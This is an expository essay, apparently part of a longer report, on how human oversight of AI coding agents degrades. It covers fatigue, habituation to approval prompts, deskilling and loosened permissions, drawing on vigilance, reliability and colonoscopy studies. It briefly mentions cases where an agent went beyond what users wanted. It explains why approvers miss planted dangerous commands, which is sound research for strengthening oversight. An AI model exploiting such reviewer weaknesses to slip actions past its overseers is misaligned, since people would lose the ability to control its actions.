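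According to WBDG, age limits work where parts wear, corrode or suffer metal fatigue, and where the data show a clear link between age and failure. They are more likely to suit simple parts than complex ones, which can fail in many ways. But even in a test of thirty identical ball bearings, the lifetimes differed so much that no replacement schedule would have worked well. This is one reason the technician in the pump example measures vibration instead of counting months.

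These percentages are for machinery, so we can't use them to tell which pattern reviewers follow. But some employers already limit how long people do work that needs close attention. European rules require airport staff to stop screening X-ray images of bags after 20 minutes and either rest or change tasks. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues tested this limit over four months at an international airport (*Time on task and task load in visual inspection*, 2023). They let 22 screeners work for up to 60 minutes, while 19 others kept to the usual 20. The airport's software added images of fictional weapons to the X-rays of real bags, so the study includes a large set of seeded tests.

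The share of fictional threats that the first group caught held steady over the session at low and average workloads and fell only when the workload was high. Buser and colleagues suggest that regulators consider raising the limit to 30 or 40 minutes. However, the screeners could stop early if they felt tired, and their sessions averaged 35 minutes. Some may have stopped before their performance fell, so the result supports a flexible limit more than a compulsory hour of screening.

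Evidence from breast cancer screening is similar. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, studied 360 experts who read the mammograms of more than a million women in England. The share of cancers they caught didn't change over 200 consecutive cases, which took most of them more than two hours. But the share of women they recalled for further tests fell from 4.7% to 3.2%, mostly because they raised fewer false alarms. After a break, the recall rate rose part of the way back. The false alarm rate therefore resembled the most common airline pattern of a poor start followed by improvement, with each break undoing some of the improvement.

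These experts also decided when to take breaks, so the study can't show what would happen to someone who had to continue without one. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues compared experts who read the same cases in opposite orders, to check that the pattern wasn't due to easier cases at the end of each session. A Norwegian study they cite found a small loss, with about 5% fewer cancers detected after 100 cases.

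### Hours, prompts or practice

All these results depend on how one measures a reviewer's age. The airport study measured it in minutes, the mammogram study measured it in cases, and a study of fading skill would measure it in months since the reviewer last did the work unaided.

Whether oversight appears to age can depend on whether time is measured in prompts or hours. In a hypothetical example, a developer approving an agent's commands has a constant 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious mistake on each prompt. The agent sends 20 prompts in the first hour and 60 in the fourth. The hourly hazard triples, from 0.02 to 0.06, which looks like wear even though the hazard per prompt has not changed. Rest would not make this developer more reliable, but slowing the agent down would cut the hourly hazard.

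Neither time on task nor the number of images viewed seems enough to predict when airport screeners will start to miss more. Buser and colleagues describe an earlier study by Meuter and Lacherez, in which hit rates stayed level when images came slowly. When screeners examined more than 5.4 images a minute, the hit rate dropped from 94% to 92% after 20 minutes and to 87% after 30. The mammogram experts showed no such drop over 200 cases. Pace is one likely reason, though the two tasks differ in many other ways. The experts could look at each mammogram for as long as they needed, within the limits of their workload, while airport screeners have a queue. A useful model of how AI reviewers' performance declines would therefore include how fast prompts arrive as well as how many the reviewer has answered.

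A single age can't describe both fatigue and loss of skill, so an organisation would need to track a reviewer's recent workload and recent practice separately. A two-week holiday rests a tired reviewer but also adds two weeks without practice. A busy month of approvals wears down the reviewer's attention and may do little to maintain their skill at writing code by hand.

### Testing people faster than life

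Waiting years to learn how a product ages is expensive, so engineers use *accelerated life testing*. They run the product under more stress than in normal use, such as extra heat or load, and record how soon it fails. Then they fit a formula linking stress to lifetime and use it to estimate the lifetime under normal conditions. An organisation might hope to do the same with reviewers by giving them a year's worth of difficult prompts in a few days.

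Jamshidi and Sadeghi (2021), in *Application of Accelerated Life Testing in Human Reliability Analysis*, tried the method on fatigue among workers in a lathe workshop. Each of their 15 initial records had a fatigue score and ratings for eight conditions, such as stress, complexity and training. They fitted a Weibull model in which fatigue depends on two of these conditions, available time and stress. On five further cases, the model's predictions were off by 8 to 14%, which they considered acceptable.

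Fifteen records are very few for this purpose, and two of them have identical ratings on all eight conditions but different fatigue scores, 0.126 and 0.134. For those ratings, the model predicts 0.115, with a 99% confidence interval from 0.073 to 0.180. Jamshidi and Sadeghi also chose the two conditions by a faulty method. They used principal component analysis, which combines all the variables into composites, and then treated the first few composites as if they were the first few conditions on their list.

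The check on five cases doesn't test the most important step, extrapolating from extreme stress to ordinary work, because all five had the highest stress rating. The model also overestimated fatigue in all five. The study measured a fatigue score rather than the time until someone failed, so it can't show whether a worker's hazard rises over time.

Even with better data, accelerated testing would work only if extra stress caused the same kind of failure sooner. A heavier load pits a bearing in much the same way as a normal load, but people change how they work when they have more to do. The busy screeners in the airport study sped up and caught fewer threats as a result, so a rushed test of reviewers might mostly measure the effects of rushing. Such a test would be even less useful for predicting lost skill, because squeezing a year of prompts into a week leaves out the months without practice.

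## Accumulated load and recovery in reviewers

In *metal fatigue*, repeated loads break a part that could easily carry any one of them. The steel in a bearing, for example, cracks after a ball has rolled over the same spot millions of times. Approval prompts might affect a reviewer in a similar way, each one using up a little attention until too little is left to catch a dangerous command. Engineers have a simple rule for adding up such loads, but it doesn't account for recovery, and people recover in ways that steel doesn't.

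### Adding up the load

To find out how much a metal can take, engineers load samples over and over at a constant level until they break. Heavier loads break them in fewer cycles. A real part carries a mixture of light and heavy loads, which the *Palmgren–Miner rule* combines:

D = Σ n/N

For each level of load, n is the number of cycles the part has undergone, and N is the number that would break it if it carried only that load. The part fails when D, the sum of n/N over all the levels, reaches 1. *Mean stress effect on Gaßner curves interpreted as shifted Wöhler curves* (2019) traces this rule to Palmgren's 1924 work on ball bearings and a later derivation by Miner, and calls it by far the most used rule in fatigue design.

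The same sum could measure a reviewer's *accumulated load*, the total of past demands weighted by difficulty. Suppose, with invented numbers, that either 200 easy prompts or 50 hard ones would exhaust a reviewer. After 100 easy prompts and 20 hard ones, D = 100/200 + 20/50 = 0.9. The reviewer could then take 20 more easy prompts or 5 more hard ones before reaching exhaustion.

The rule assumes that the order of the loads doesn't matter, which is often wrong even for materials. In the tests in *Progressive Damage Modelling and Fatigue Life Prediction of Plain-weave Composite Laminates* (2021), damaged composite sheets that carried light loads before heavy ones failed before D reached 1, while those that carried the heavy loads first lasted past 1. Standard methods of counting load cycles discard the order entirely (*Probabilistic characterization of the effect of transient stochastic loads*,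 2020). Engineers know the rule is inaccurate, but according to *A non-linear damage accumulation fatigue model for predicting strain life* (2012), they keep using it because it is simple and needs very little data. Better models need many more experiments, which would be an even bigger obstacle in studies of reviewers.

The rule also assumes that damage does not heal. That is true of a cracked bearing left idle over a weekend, but plainly false of a reviewer, at least when the damage is tiredness.

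*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* simulates workload with a counter that rises by one each time the system gives the human a task, regardless of difficulty. The counter resets to zero between sessions to represent a night's sleep. This makes it a Palmgren–Miner sum with a single load level and complete overnight repair.

### What 1,053 testers missed

In Anthropic's August 2026 experiment, 1,053 testers caught 13.6% of planted dangerous commands, while auto mode's classifier caught 89%. The experiment is the most direct measurement so far of how detection changes as approval prompts add up. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about their approvals.

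Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, while the testers refused only 6 that the classifier allowed. Together they would have stopped 943 commands, barely more than the 937 that the classifier stopped alone. The testers caught about 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked, but only 5% of the 116 that it allowed. A person who reviews only what an automated check allows may therefore be worse at catching those commands than the ones the check already blocks, though six catches are too few to be sure.

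The 89% applies to plainly dangerous commands. In Anthropic's earlier test on 52 real cases where Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, the classifier missed 17%. That version also blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff.

The classifier's catch rate stayed flat through a session, while the testers' fell. As an illustration, we can draw an exponential curve through their early rate of about 17% and their rate of about 5% after 50 or more prompts, treated as prompt 50:

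detection probability after n prompts = 17% × e^(−0.0245n)

On this exponential curve, the detection probability halves about every 28 prompts. But two points aren't enough to establish the curve's shape. A straight line through them reaches zero at about prompt 71, while the exponential gives 1.5% at prompt 100. The later point is also vague, because "50 or more" has no upper limit. If those testers had answered 80 prompts on average, the probability on the exponential curve would halve every 45 prompts instead.

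The testers who had answered many prompts may also have differed from the others from the start, since someone who approves everything at a glance gets through prompts faster than someone who reads them. Unless the number of prompts each tester saw before the dangerous one was assigned at random, some of the drop could come from this difference rather than from decline.

Whatever its shape, the decline explains few of the misses. Testers already missed about 83% of the dangerous commands early in a session. If all 1,053 had performed at that early level, they would have caught about 179 commands instead of 143. The decline accounts for roughly 36 of the 910 misses, or 4%, which is the most that better-timed breaks could have prevented.

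People do much better when they expect danger. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* reports on a browser game in which players approve or deny a coding agent's commands against the clock. Over more than 40,000 runs, the average player missed about one threat in three. Players missed 11.7% of obviously destructive commands, such as one that deletes every file on the machine. They knew they were looking for threats, and about 34% of the commands were threats, far more than any developer sees at work. Some players did well only by refusing nearly everything. While 35% caught every threat, only 21% did so while blocking no more than one in five safe commands.

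The game shows a small decline too. Players improved over the first few commands, then missed more towards the end of a run, whether the run was long or short. Fatigue could explain this, but the author suggests that players may also have rushed as the clock ran out. The gap between the game and Anthropic's experiment is far larger than the change within either one. Reviewers' initial expectations of what they will see seem to matter more than how many prompts they have answered that day.

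### Tuning out a familiar warning

Some of Anthropic's testers may have brought habits from earlier work with coding agents, so their low starting point could reflect load accumulated there. Psychologists call a weaker response to something after repeated exposure *habituation*. Unlike tiredness, it is specific to the thing repeated, so a person who has stopped reading one kind of prompt may still pay close attention to another.

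Usage data from Claude Code fit this description. Anthropic reports that users reject 3% of permission prompts but 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. A developer who was simply tired would probably approve both. However, a plan gives a developer more to disagree with than a routine command does, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, tracked habituation over days and weeks, which few earlier studies had done. They also describe a 2013 experiment by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues that closely resembles Anthropic's. People clicked through the same message many times in quick succession, and when the text then changed, only 14% noticed immediately.

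In their first experiment, Vance and colleagues showed computer security warnings to 15 people in a brain scanner for about half an hour a day over five days. Each warning appeared four times a day. Half the warnings always looked the same, and the other half changed colour, gained a symbol, or jiggled or zoomed as they appeared. An eye tracker counted *fixations*, the moments when the eye rests on one spot, to measure how thoroughly people looked. The team also mixed in new images every day to tell habituation from general tiredness.

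People made 9.1 fixations per viewing of a warning on the first day and 7.4 on the fifth. Within a day, each repeat of a warning reduced fixations by about 0.25, or 0.76 over three repeats. Roughly half of that loss (0.37) was recovered by the next morning, and the rest carried over. Activity in visual areas of the brain showed a similar decline and partial recovery. Warnings that changed their appearance held people's attention better, both within a day and across the week.

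Fixations are only a proxy for how people respond to a warning, so the team also ran a field experiment. For three working weeks, 102 students installed and ranked three phone apps a day from an online store. The researchers controlled the store but told the students it was unconnected to the study. Before each installation, a warning listed the app's permissions. The researchers instructed the students to refuse any app that requested one of four risky permissions, such as selling their browsing data or recording from the microphone at any time.

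| Warnings | Risky apps refused at the start | Risky apps refused after three weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Same appearance every time | 87% | 55% |
| Changing appearance | 87% | 76% |
| All students | 87% | 64% |

The students saw only about five warnings a day, which can hardly have tired them. Habituation explains why the students with changing warnings kept refusing more of the risky apps. The students might also have learned that nothing bad happened when they ignored a warning, which would be a reasonable conclusion rather than a lapse. But both groups could have learned this equally well, so it doesn't explain the difference between them.

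In Vance and colleagues' statistical model, each further warning that looked the same lowered the odds of a refusal by about 2.7%, so the odds halved every 26 warnings. If we treat the later of Anthropic's two catch rates as the rate at prompt 50, the odds of a catch fell by almost the same proportion per prompt. The match is probably luck, because Anthropic's rates are rounded and the students took more than five days to see 26 warnings. Time away also seemed to help the students, whose odds of refusing a risky app were about twice as high after a break of a day or more, though this result was only just statistically significant.

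A similar change appears among people who review code from AI agents. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 11,429 reviews by 400 people on GitHub over seven months, each of a pull request (a proposed change to a project's code). The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the early half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the late half. With reviews ordered by the reviewer's experience, the rate rose from 27.9% in the first tenth to 42.4% in the last.

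The number of past reviews predicted this rise in approval rates and the calendar date did not, as expected under a load model. Reviewers also wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines of code, and those whose approval rates rose most tended to cut their comments most. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same months, so the reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general.

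Yu and colleagues did not measure code quality directly, however, and all four of the main agents received updates during the study. If the agents improved, reviewers were right to approve more and comment less. The data also don't show how many bad changes got through. The study shows that reviewers' behaviour drifted with exposure over months, but not that their detection probability fell.

### The vigilance decrement

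Research on how attention fades within a session goes back to the Second World War. *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes how British airmen using radar to search for German submarines over the Bay of Biscay missed more signals as their long flights went on, although they were well trained and had good reason to try hard. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate. He had people watch a clock-like display for two hours and report occasional irregular movements of its pointer. Their accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and more slowly after that. Psychologists call this decline the *vigilance decrement*.

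In later studies, the decline in performance was usually complete after 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it came in the first 15. So performance falls and then levels off, whereas a Palmgren–Miner sum keeps growing with every load until the part breaks. Fatigue within a session therefore doesn't call for a forecast weeks ahead. If a reviewer's performance levels off below the failure threshold, oversight fails within about half an hour, and if it levels off above the threshold, this fatigue never causes oversight to fail.

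According to Klein and Feltmate, the dispute over whether people lose sensitivity or only adopt a stricter criterion dates to 1963, when two research teams reached opposite conclusions. In 1979, Raja Parasuraman proposed a way to reconcile them. In his review of earlier studies, sensitivity fell only when events came quickly and people had to compare each one with a standard held in memory. The 1995 meta-analysis found sensitivity losses in a much wider range of tasks.

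A 2016 experiment by Thomson and colleagues challenged that finding. Participants watched a stream of words for the names of four-legged animals. In one group, some of the other words named animals without four legs, which produced enough false alarms to measure properly. When the researchers compared responses to these words with responses to real targets, participants' criterion had become stricter but their sensitivity had not fallen. Klein and Feltmate still think it is unwarranted to conclude that sensitivity never falls.

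Not all proposed causes of a stricter criterion resemble wear. One is that people begin a watch expecting more signals than there are and adjust as they learn the true rate. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* describes another, that motivation and effort make people more cautious about responding. A reviewer who has adjusted to rare threats hasn't used anything up, so rest wouldn't necessarily change their criterion.

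Mackworth found that a half-hour break, a mid-watch telephone call or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decrement. Urging people to pay attention did nothing. The call may have helped by breaking the monotony, and probably not by letting the watcher rest, since answering a telephone takes some effort. For a developer, this suggests that a change of task could help as much as a pause.

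Approving commands also differs from watching a radar screen because a developer clicks "approve" repeatedly and must hold back when something looks wrong, while a radar observer does nothing most of the time and must act when a signal appears. Some laboratory tasks resemble approval work, such as pressing a key for every digit except 3. Skinner and Giesbrecht note that performance on these tasks also depends on the ability to suppress a habitual response, and they prefer other tasks for studying vigilance on its own. The classic vigilance curves may therefore be a poor guide to how quickly approvals become automatic.

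### Load that fades overnight

Adding recovery to the Palmgren–Miner sum takes one more number. Suppose that each working day adds a load of a, on a scale where oversight fails if the load reaches 1. Suppose also that a share r of the load a reviewer carries in the evening is still there the next morning. Then:

next morning's load = r × (this morning's load + a)

If every day adds the same load, the total rises until the amount that fades each night equals the amount added each day. The morning load settles at ra/(1 − r), and the evening load, the day's highest, at a/(1 − r). The illustration below uses a daily load of 0.4, which is 80 easy prompts for the reviewer who can take 200.

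| Share of load that survives the night | Morning load settles at | Evening load settles at | Oversight first fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.40 | never |
| 0.3 | 0.17 | 0.57 | never |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.80 | never |
| 0.7 | 0.93 | 1.33 | on day 4 |
| 1 | keeps rising | keeps rising | on day 3 |

The bottom row is the original Palmgren–Miner rule, in which accumulated load never fades. The top row is the complete overnight reset in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*.

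Oversight never fails in this model as long as a/(1 − r) stays below 1, which means that the daily load, a, is less than the share that fades each night, 1 − r. If half the load fades, the reviewer can answer just under 100 easy prompts a day indefinitely. Because the reviewer then has no end of life to forecast, an engineer should estimate how many prompts a day the reviewer can sustain instead of the reviewer's remaining useful life.

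The reviewer can still cross that limit if the work grows. If the reviewer starts at 80 easy prompts a day and the number rises by 5% a month, it passes 100 in about five months. A reviewer who starts the morning at 0.4 can also fail that same day if an unusually busy shift adds 0.6. If such shifts come at random, the daily risk of failure (the hazard) is roughly constant and doesn't rise over time as it would with wear.

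A reviewer who fails during the week can recover over the weekend and fail again the next week. For the reviewer in the table who keeps 70% of the load overnight, suppose that each of the three nights from Friday evening to Monday morning removes 30% of the remaining load. In the first week, the load passes 1 on Thursday. It starts the next Monday at about 0.38 and passes 1 again on Wednesday, and the same happens every week after that. The reviewer's forecast life is only a few days, but each weekend restores most of it, whereas a bearing never recovers in this way.

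The eye-tracking results of Vance and colleagues suggest that r is about one half, at least for attention to warnings on the first night. Their later results fit the model less well. If a fixed share of the load fades each night, the amount recovered should grow during the week as the load builds up, but it shrank in the eye-tracking data and showed no clear trend in the brain scans or the field experiment.

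A possible explanation is that some of the load fades quickly and some hardly fades at all. Yu and colleagues found that reviewers' approvals drifted over months, which would be hard to explain if a night or a weekend removed most of the load. The drift could also have another cause, such as better code. A second, slower load would also make a long forecast possible again. In a hypothetical case, a reviewer's fast load settles at 0.6 each evening within a week or two. A slow load grows by 0.006 a day and loses only 1% a night, so it would also eventually settle at 0.6. The total reaches 1 after about 110 working days. For the first few weeks, this reviewer would look as stable as one who could continue indefinitely.

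No one has measured a fast and a slow load in people who oversee AI. This would require giving the same reviewers seeded tests at the start and end of several days, and again after holidays and after months of work. Rest would reduce the fast load, but if the slow load is mostly habituation, redesigning the prompt might help more than rest.

### Models of lost sleep

Sleep researchers have built models with this kind of structure for decades. The best known is the two-process model. One process is a need for sleep that builds up while a person is awake and falls while they sleep. The other is the body clock, which makes people sleepier at some hours than at others. *Mathematical Models for Sleep-Wake Dynamics* (Skeldon, Dijk and Derks, 2014) compares the two-process model with a newer model of the brain cells that control sleep.

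Later versions add a slow variable to account for the effects of many short nights in a row. *Modeling the adenosine system as a modulator of cognitive performance* explains that this variable changes the level that the fast need for sleep moves towards. Someone who has slept badly for weeks is therefore worse off after an ordinary day than someone who hasn't. The paper's own model replaces these abstract quantities with adenosine, a chemical in the brain, and the receptors it acts on. It describes performance during total sleep loss, weeks of short sleep and recovery about as well as the best older models.

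Unlike the load model, these models take sleep times and the time of day as inputs, but not what a person did while awake. A sleep model would therefore predict the same alertness at 4 p.m. for two developers who slept the same hours, even if one had answered 10 prompts that day and the other 300. The load model's predictions for those two would differ, but they would be the same for two developers with equal workloads, even if one had slept three hours and the other eight. An organisation with reviewers on night shifts would probably need both kinds of model.

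Turning sleepiness into a detection probability is harder. Human reliability analysis often starts from a general probability of error and multiplies it by a factor for conditions such as stress, and experts mostly choose the factors by judgement. *Inclusion of Fatigue Effects in Human Reliability Analysis* (Griffith, 2013) instead uses published experiments to derive factors for sleep loss, comparing the probability of error with and without enough sleep. The resulting ratios suit tasks where errors are rare, but they can produce probabilities above 100% when reviewers miss most of what they look for. Anthropic's testers missed 83% of dangerous commands early on, so any factor above about 1.2 would push their miss rate past 100%.

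Van Dongen (2017), in *Toward a Common Metric for Risk Assessment across Diverse Factors*, avoids this problem by measuring the ratio of usable signal to random noise in a person's responses during a ten-minute reaction-time test. A drop of 3 decibels means the ratio has halved, whatever the person's starting level. Van Dongen proposes using the measure to calculate the reliability of partly automated systems that include sleep-deprived people, and much AI oversight fits that description. But the test measures reaction speed, so it could miss a developer who responds quickly to prompts without understanding them.

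### When sending more actions to a person lets more harm through

If each prompt adds to a reviewer's load, a system that asks for approval too often weakens the review it depends on. Turan (2026) simulated this in *Oversight Has a Capacity* with 125 actions a coding agent might take, most of them chosen to be hard to judge. Turan labelled 42 of the 125 safe and the other 83 dangerous to run without approval. An AI model gave each action a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions below a chosen score ran automatically, and the rest went to a simulated human reviewer.

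The reviewer catches every dangerous action at first. Once the number of reviews exceeds the reviewer's *capacity*, each further review lowers the chance of catching a dangerous action by 2 percentage points, down to a minimum of 20%. With a capacity of 25, for example, the reviewer reaches that minimum after 65 reviews. Turan then varied the cut-off score to find what share of actions should go to the reviewer.

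| Reviews before decline begins | Best share of actions to send | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if all are sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In each case, sending everything to the reviewer let through more danger than sending about two thirds. A calculation with Turan's rate of decline shows why. Suppose the reviewer currently catches 80% of dangerous actions, and the next action has a 5% chance of being dangerous. Sending it for review prevents 0.04 harms on average (80% of 5%), but lowers the reviewer's chance of catching each later dangerous action by 2 percentage points. If ten dangerous actions are still to come before the reviewer reaches the minimum, that decline lets through 0.2 more harms on average, five times as many as the review prevents.

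Turan says the result depends on the assumed curve. The idea of a tiring reviewer comes from *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, and neither simulation used a curve fitted to people who review agents' actions. If each review lowered the reviewer's performance by much less than 2 points, sending everything for review could be best. The English mammogram readers caught as many cancers late in a run of 200 cases as at the start, so some reviewers' capacity may be larger than any normal day's work. Turan's reviewer also never takes a break, so the simulation overstates the harm of many reviews for someone who recovers between batches.

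The simulated reviewer is also unrealistically good because it starts out perfect, whereas Turan notes that real reviewers make mistakes even when fresh. About two thirds of the actions in the test were dangerous, so the percentages in the table are weak evidence about ordinary work, where nearly all actions are harmless.

The advice to send people fewer prompts is still reasonable, provided that something else checks the actions they no longer see. Developers who loosen their permission settings also reduce their load, but may leave those actions unchecked. Fewer prompts can at best return reviewers to their performance when fresh, which is 100% in Turan's simulation but was about 17% in Anthropic's experiment.

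## Unused skills, loosened rules and weaker incentives

Sending reviewers fewer prompts protects their attention but gives them less practice. Over months and years, oversight can weaken even among people who are never overworked, because they stop doing the work that taught them to spot errors. They may also give the AI standing permissions that nobody revisits, or check less because careful checking is rarely rewarded. A model of accumulated load would not capture any of these changes.

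### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge looked at industrial plants whose operators had gone from running a process by hand to watching a computer run it. Designers often automate because they consider people unreliable, but they leave people the tasks they can't work out how to automate, including taking over when the automatic system fails.

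Bainbridge argued that the manual skill and understanding of the process that operators need to take over from automation both fade with disuse. An experienced operator may lose that proficiency after years of monitoring. Operators also have to step in when something has already gone wrong, which takes more skill than usual. The first generation of monitors learned the job by hand, but their successors never will. Her final irony is that the most successful automation, which rarely requires human intervention, may require the most spending on training. She suggested letting operators run the process by hand for a short time each shift, or practise on a simulator.

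*The Institutional Window* (2026) turns this last irony into a formula. In its model, people gain skill when they work actively on a case where the AI fails, and lose skill on the cases they leave to the AI. Their skill holds steady only if they work actively on at least this share of cases:

h = γ / (φπ + γ)

Here π is the AI's failure rate, φ is how fast people learn from failures, and γ is how fast unused skill fades. If φ is ten times γ, people need to work actively on 50% of cases when the AI fails one time in ten, and on 91% when it fails one time in a hundred. For radiologists, the paper's estimates put the share above 90%.

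These high shares depend on the assumption that people learn nothing from cases the AI gets right. If checking a correct output taught a tenth as much as finding a failure, the shares in the example would drop to 34% and 48%. The required share would still rise as the AI improves, but an organisation could plausibly meet it. As evidence that checking may not give people good practice, the paper cites a 2023 study in which inexperienced readers gave correct ratings 79.7% of the time when the AI's suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. But this comparison measures how easily wrong suggestions misled people, not what they learned from checking.

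### Colonoscopy with and without AI

The best-known evidence that experienced people lose skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI system that marks suspected growths on the screen during colonoscopies. The date of each examination then determined whether the system was on, so some examinations were still done without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025, The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology) compares examinations without AI in the three months before the system arrived and the three months after. The 19 doctors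 had almost 28 years' experience on average, and their detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The doctors' workload changed at the same time. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. Examinations, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382 over similar periods. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), suggested that this increase might explain the drop. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, but not for the doctors' workload.

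The results with AI suggest that something besides the doctors' ability to work without it also changed. Doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, fewer than the same doctors had found without AI a few months earlier, though the difference wasn't statistically significant after adjustment. In randomized trials, this kind of AI raises the detection rate by about 8 percentage points, so if the doctors had only become worse at working without help, their results with AI should have been better than before. Budzyń and colleagues propose instead that the trials overstate the benefit of AI because they compare it with doctors whose skills AI has already weakened.

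A before-and-after comparison also can't show how a decline would continue. *The Human in the Loop Has a Half-Life* (ThirdMind, 2026), an essay by an AI author, treats the Polish result as a loss of 6 points every three months. At that rate, these doctors would have found no adenomas within another year.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. The trial measured how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

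| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The rate after AI did not differ significantly from the rate before in either group. The trial can't rule out a modest loss, because a drop of up to about five points among the six experienced doctors would still fit the data. Three of those six got worse and three got better.

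Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish decline may be real but temporary. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. If the decline is temporary, the Polish doctors may have come to rely on AI without losing the ability to work alone. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors became less motivated and focused when working without AI. A loss that disappears once people stop using AI would be more like tiredness than wear, although it would last as long as they kept using it.

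However, timing can't be the whole explanation. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) reports on a Japanese centre that installed AI in half of its examination units and followed its doctors for three years. The doctors used AI throughout, as in Poland, but their detection rate without it didn't decline. Experience gained over those three years could have hidden some loss of skill. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, concludes that the evidence doesn't establish how large or lasting such harms are. An organisation couldn't responsibly set a retraining date from these studies.

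### People who never learned

Some people can't check an AI's work because they never learned to do that work themselves. Anthropic researchers Shen and Tamkin studied this in a randomized trial published in January 2026. As *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) describes it, 52 software developers did a learning task with or without AI, then took a test without it. Those who had used AI scored 17% lower and weren't significantly faster at the task. The gap was about 0.74 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, roughly 77% of the developers who learned without AI would score above the average of those who learned with it.

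The developers who delegated the work to the AI scored lowest. According to ThirdMind, the developers were learning a new programming library, and the gap was widest in debugging, which is similar to reviewing AI-written code. The trial measured how much people learned in one sitting, not whether they lost existing skills, so it provides little evidence about what happens to a developer with ten years' experience.

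Learners can also improve with AI, but more slowly. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles, then were offered AI help at a high price, at a low price or not at all, and finally solved more puzzles alone. Average scores rose by 1.95 points without AI, 1.66 with expensive help and 1.32 with cheap help. The evidence for a difference between the no-AI and cheap-help groups is weak, since it misses the usual 5% standard even on a one-sided test. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), a study of six doctors, found the opposite pattern, as those who trained with AI performed better later. An AI that points at a growth on a screen may teach people what to look for in a way that an AI that writes a whole program doesn't.

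A short refresher may restore a skill that someone has lost, but someone who never learned it needs the original training. Only the loss of a skill produces a decline that a model can forecast.

A team's average detection probability can fall even if no member's does. Suppose ten reviewers who learned the work by hand each have a detection probability of 0.8. Each year two of them leave, and two people who learned with AI replace them at 0.6. The average falls by 0.04 a year for five years, to 0.6. An organisation that saw only the average might send everyone on a refresher course, which would do little for newcomers who never learned the work by hand.

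### Forecasting when a skill will fade

Psychologists measure how skills fade by training people, leaving them without practice for a set time and testing them again. The resulting *retention curve* usually falls quickly at first and then more slowly. *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention*, a 1998 meta-analysis by Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, found an average loss of about 1.4 standard deviations after more than a year without practice. Performance declined more on mental tasks than on physical ones, which is a concern for code review because it is mental work.

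An average curve can't tell a manager when a particular person needs practice, so some models estimate the rate of forgetting from that person's own record. Settles and Meeder (2016), in *A Trainable Spaced Repetition Model for Language Learning*, used a simple version for the language app Duolingo:

chance of a correct answer = 2^(−t/h)

Here t is the time since the last practice and h is the half-life of the memory, the time after which the chance of a correct answer has fallen to 50%. The app estimates h from the learner's past right and wrong answers, and h tends to grow with successful practice. This half-life describes one person's fading performance and, unlike Ord's half-life for AI agents, doesn't assume a constant hazard.

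The equation can forecast remaining life directly. If the failure threshold is a chance of success of θ, performance reaches it after h × log₂(1/θ), where h is the half-life. With a threshold of 80%, that is about a third of the half-life. For example, a reviewer with a half-life of 10 months would need practice after 3.2 months. If the practice doubled the half-life, the next session could wait 6.4 months. A poor result would shorten the estimate and bring the next session forward, much as a jump in vibration means a bearing is replaced sooner.

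Lindsey, Shroyer and colleagues (2014) tested this kind of scheduling in *Improving Students' Long-Term Knowledge Retention Through Personalized Review*. During a semester of middle-school Spanish, software chose what each student should review, using a model of memory and the students' earlier answers. In an exam after the semester, students remembered 16.5% more of the material they reviewed this way than of material they studied in one block, and 10% more than of material they reviewed on a spaced schedule that was the same for everyone. All three methods used the same amount of review time.

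This is probably the closest research on people has come to condition-based maintenance, in which engineers service each part according to its own readings. Researchers at the US Air Force Research Laboratory have applied a related model, the Predictive Performance Equation, to refresher training in cardiopulmonary resuscitation, which is nearer to a working skill than vocabulary is.

The model would be harder to fit for oversight of AI, because a reviewer might see only a few seeded tests a month, whereas a language app collects thousands of answers that it can mark immediately. A coding agent's mistakes also change with each new model, unlike the meaning of a Spanish word. The method would better suit stable parts of the job, such as reading a database command and predicting what it will delete.

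### How rules loosen

Even skilled, attentive reviewers can't stop an action they never see. Organisations and users decide which actions need approval, and they have reasons to require it for fewer actions.

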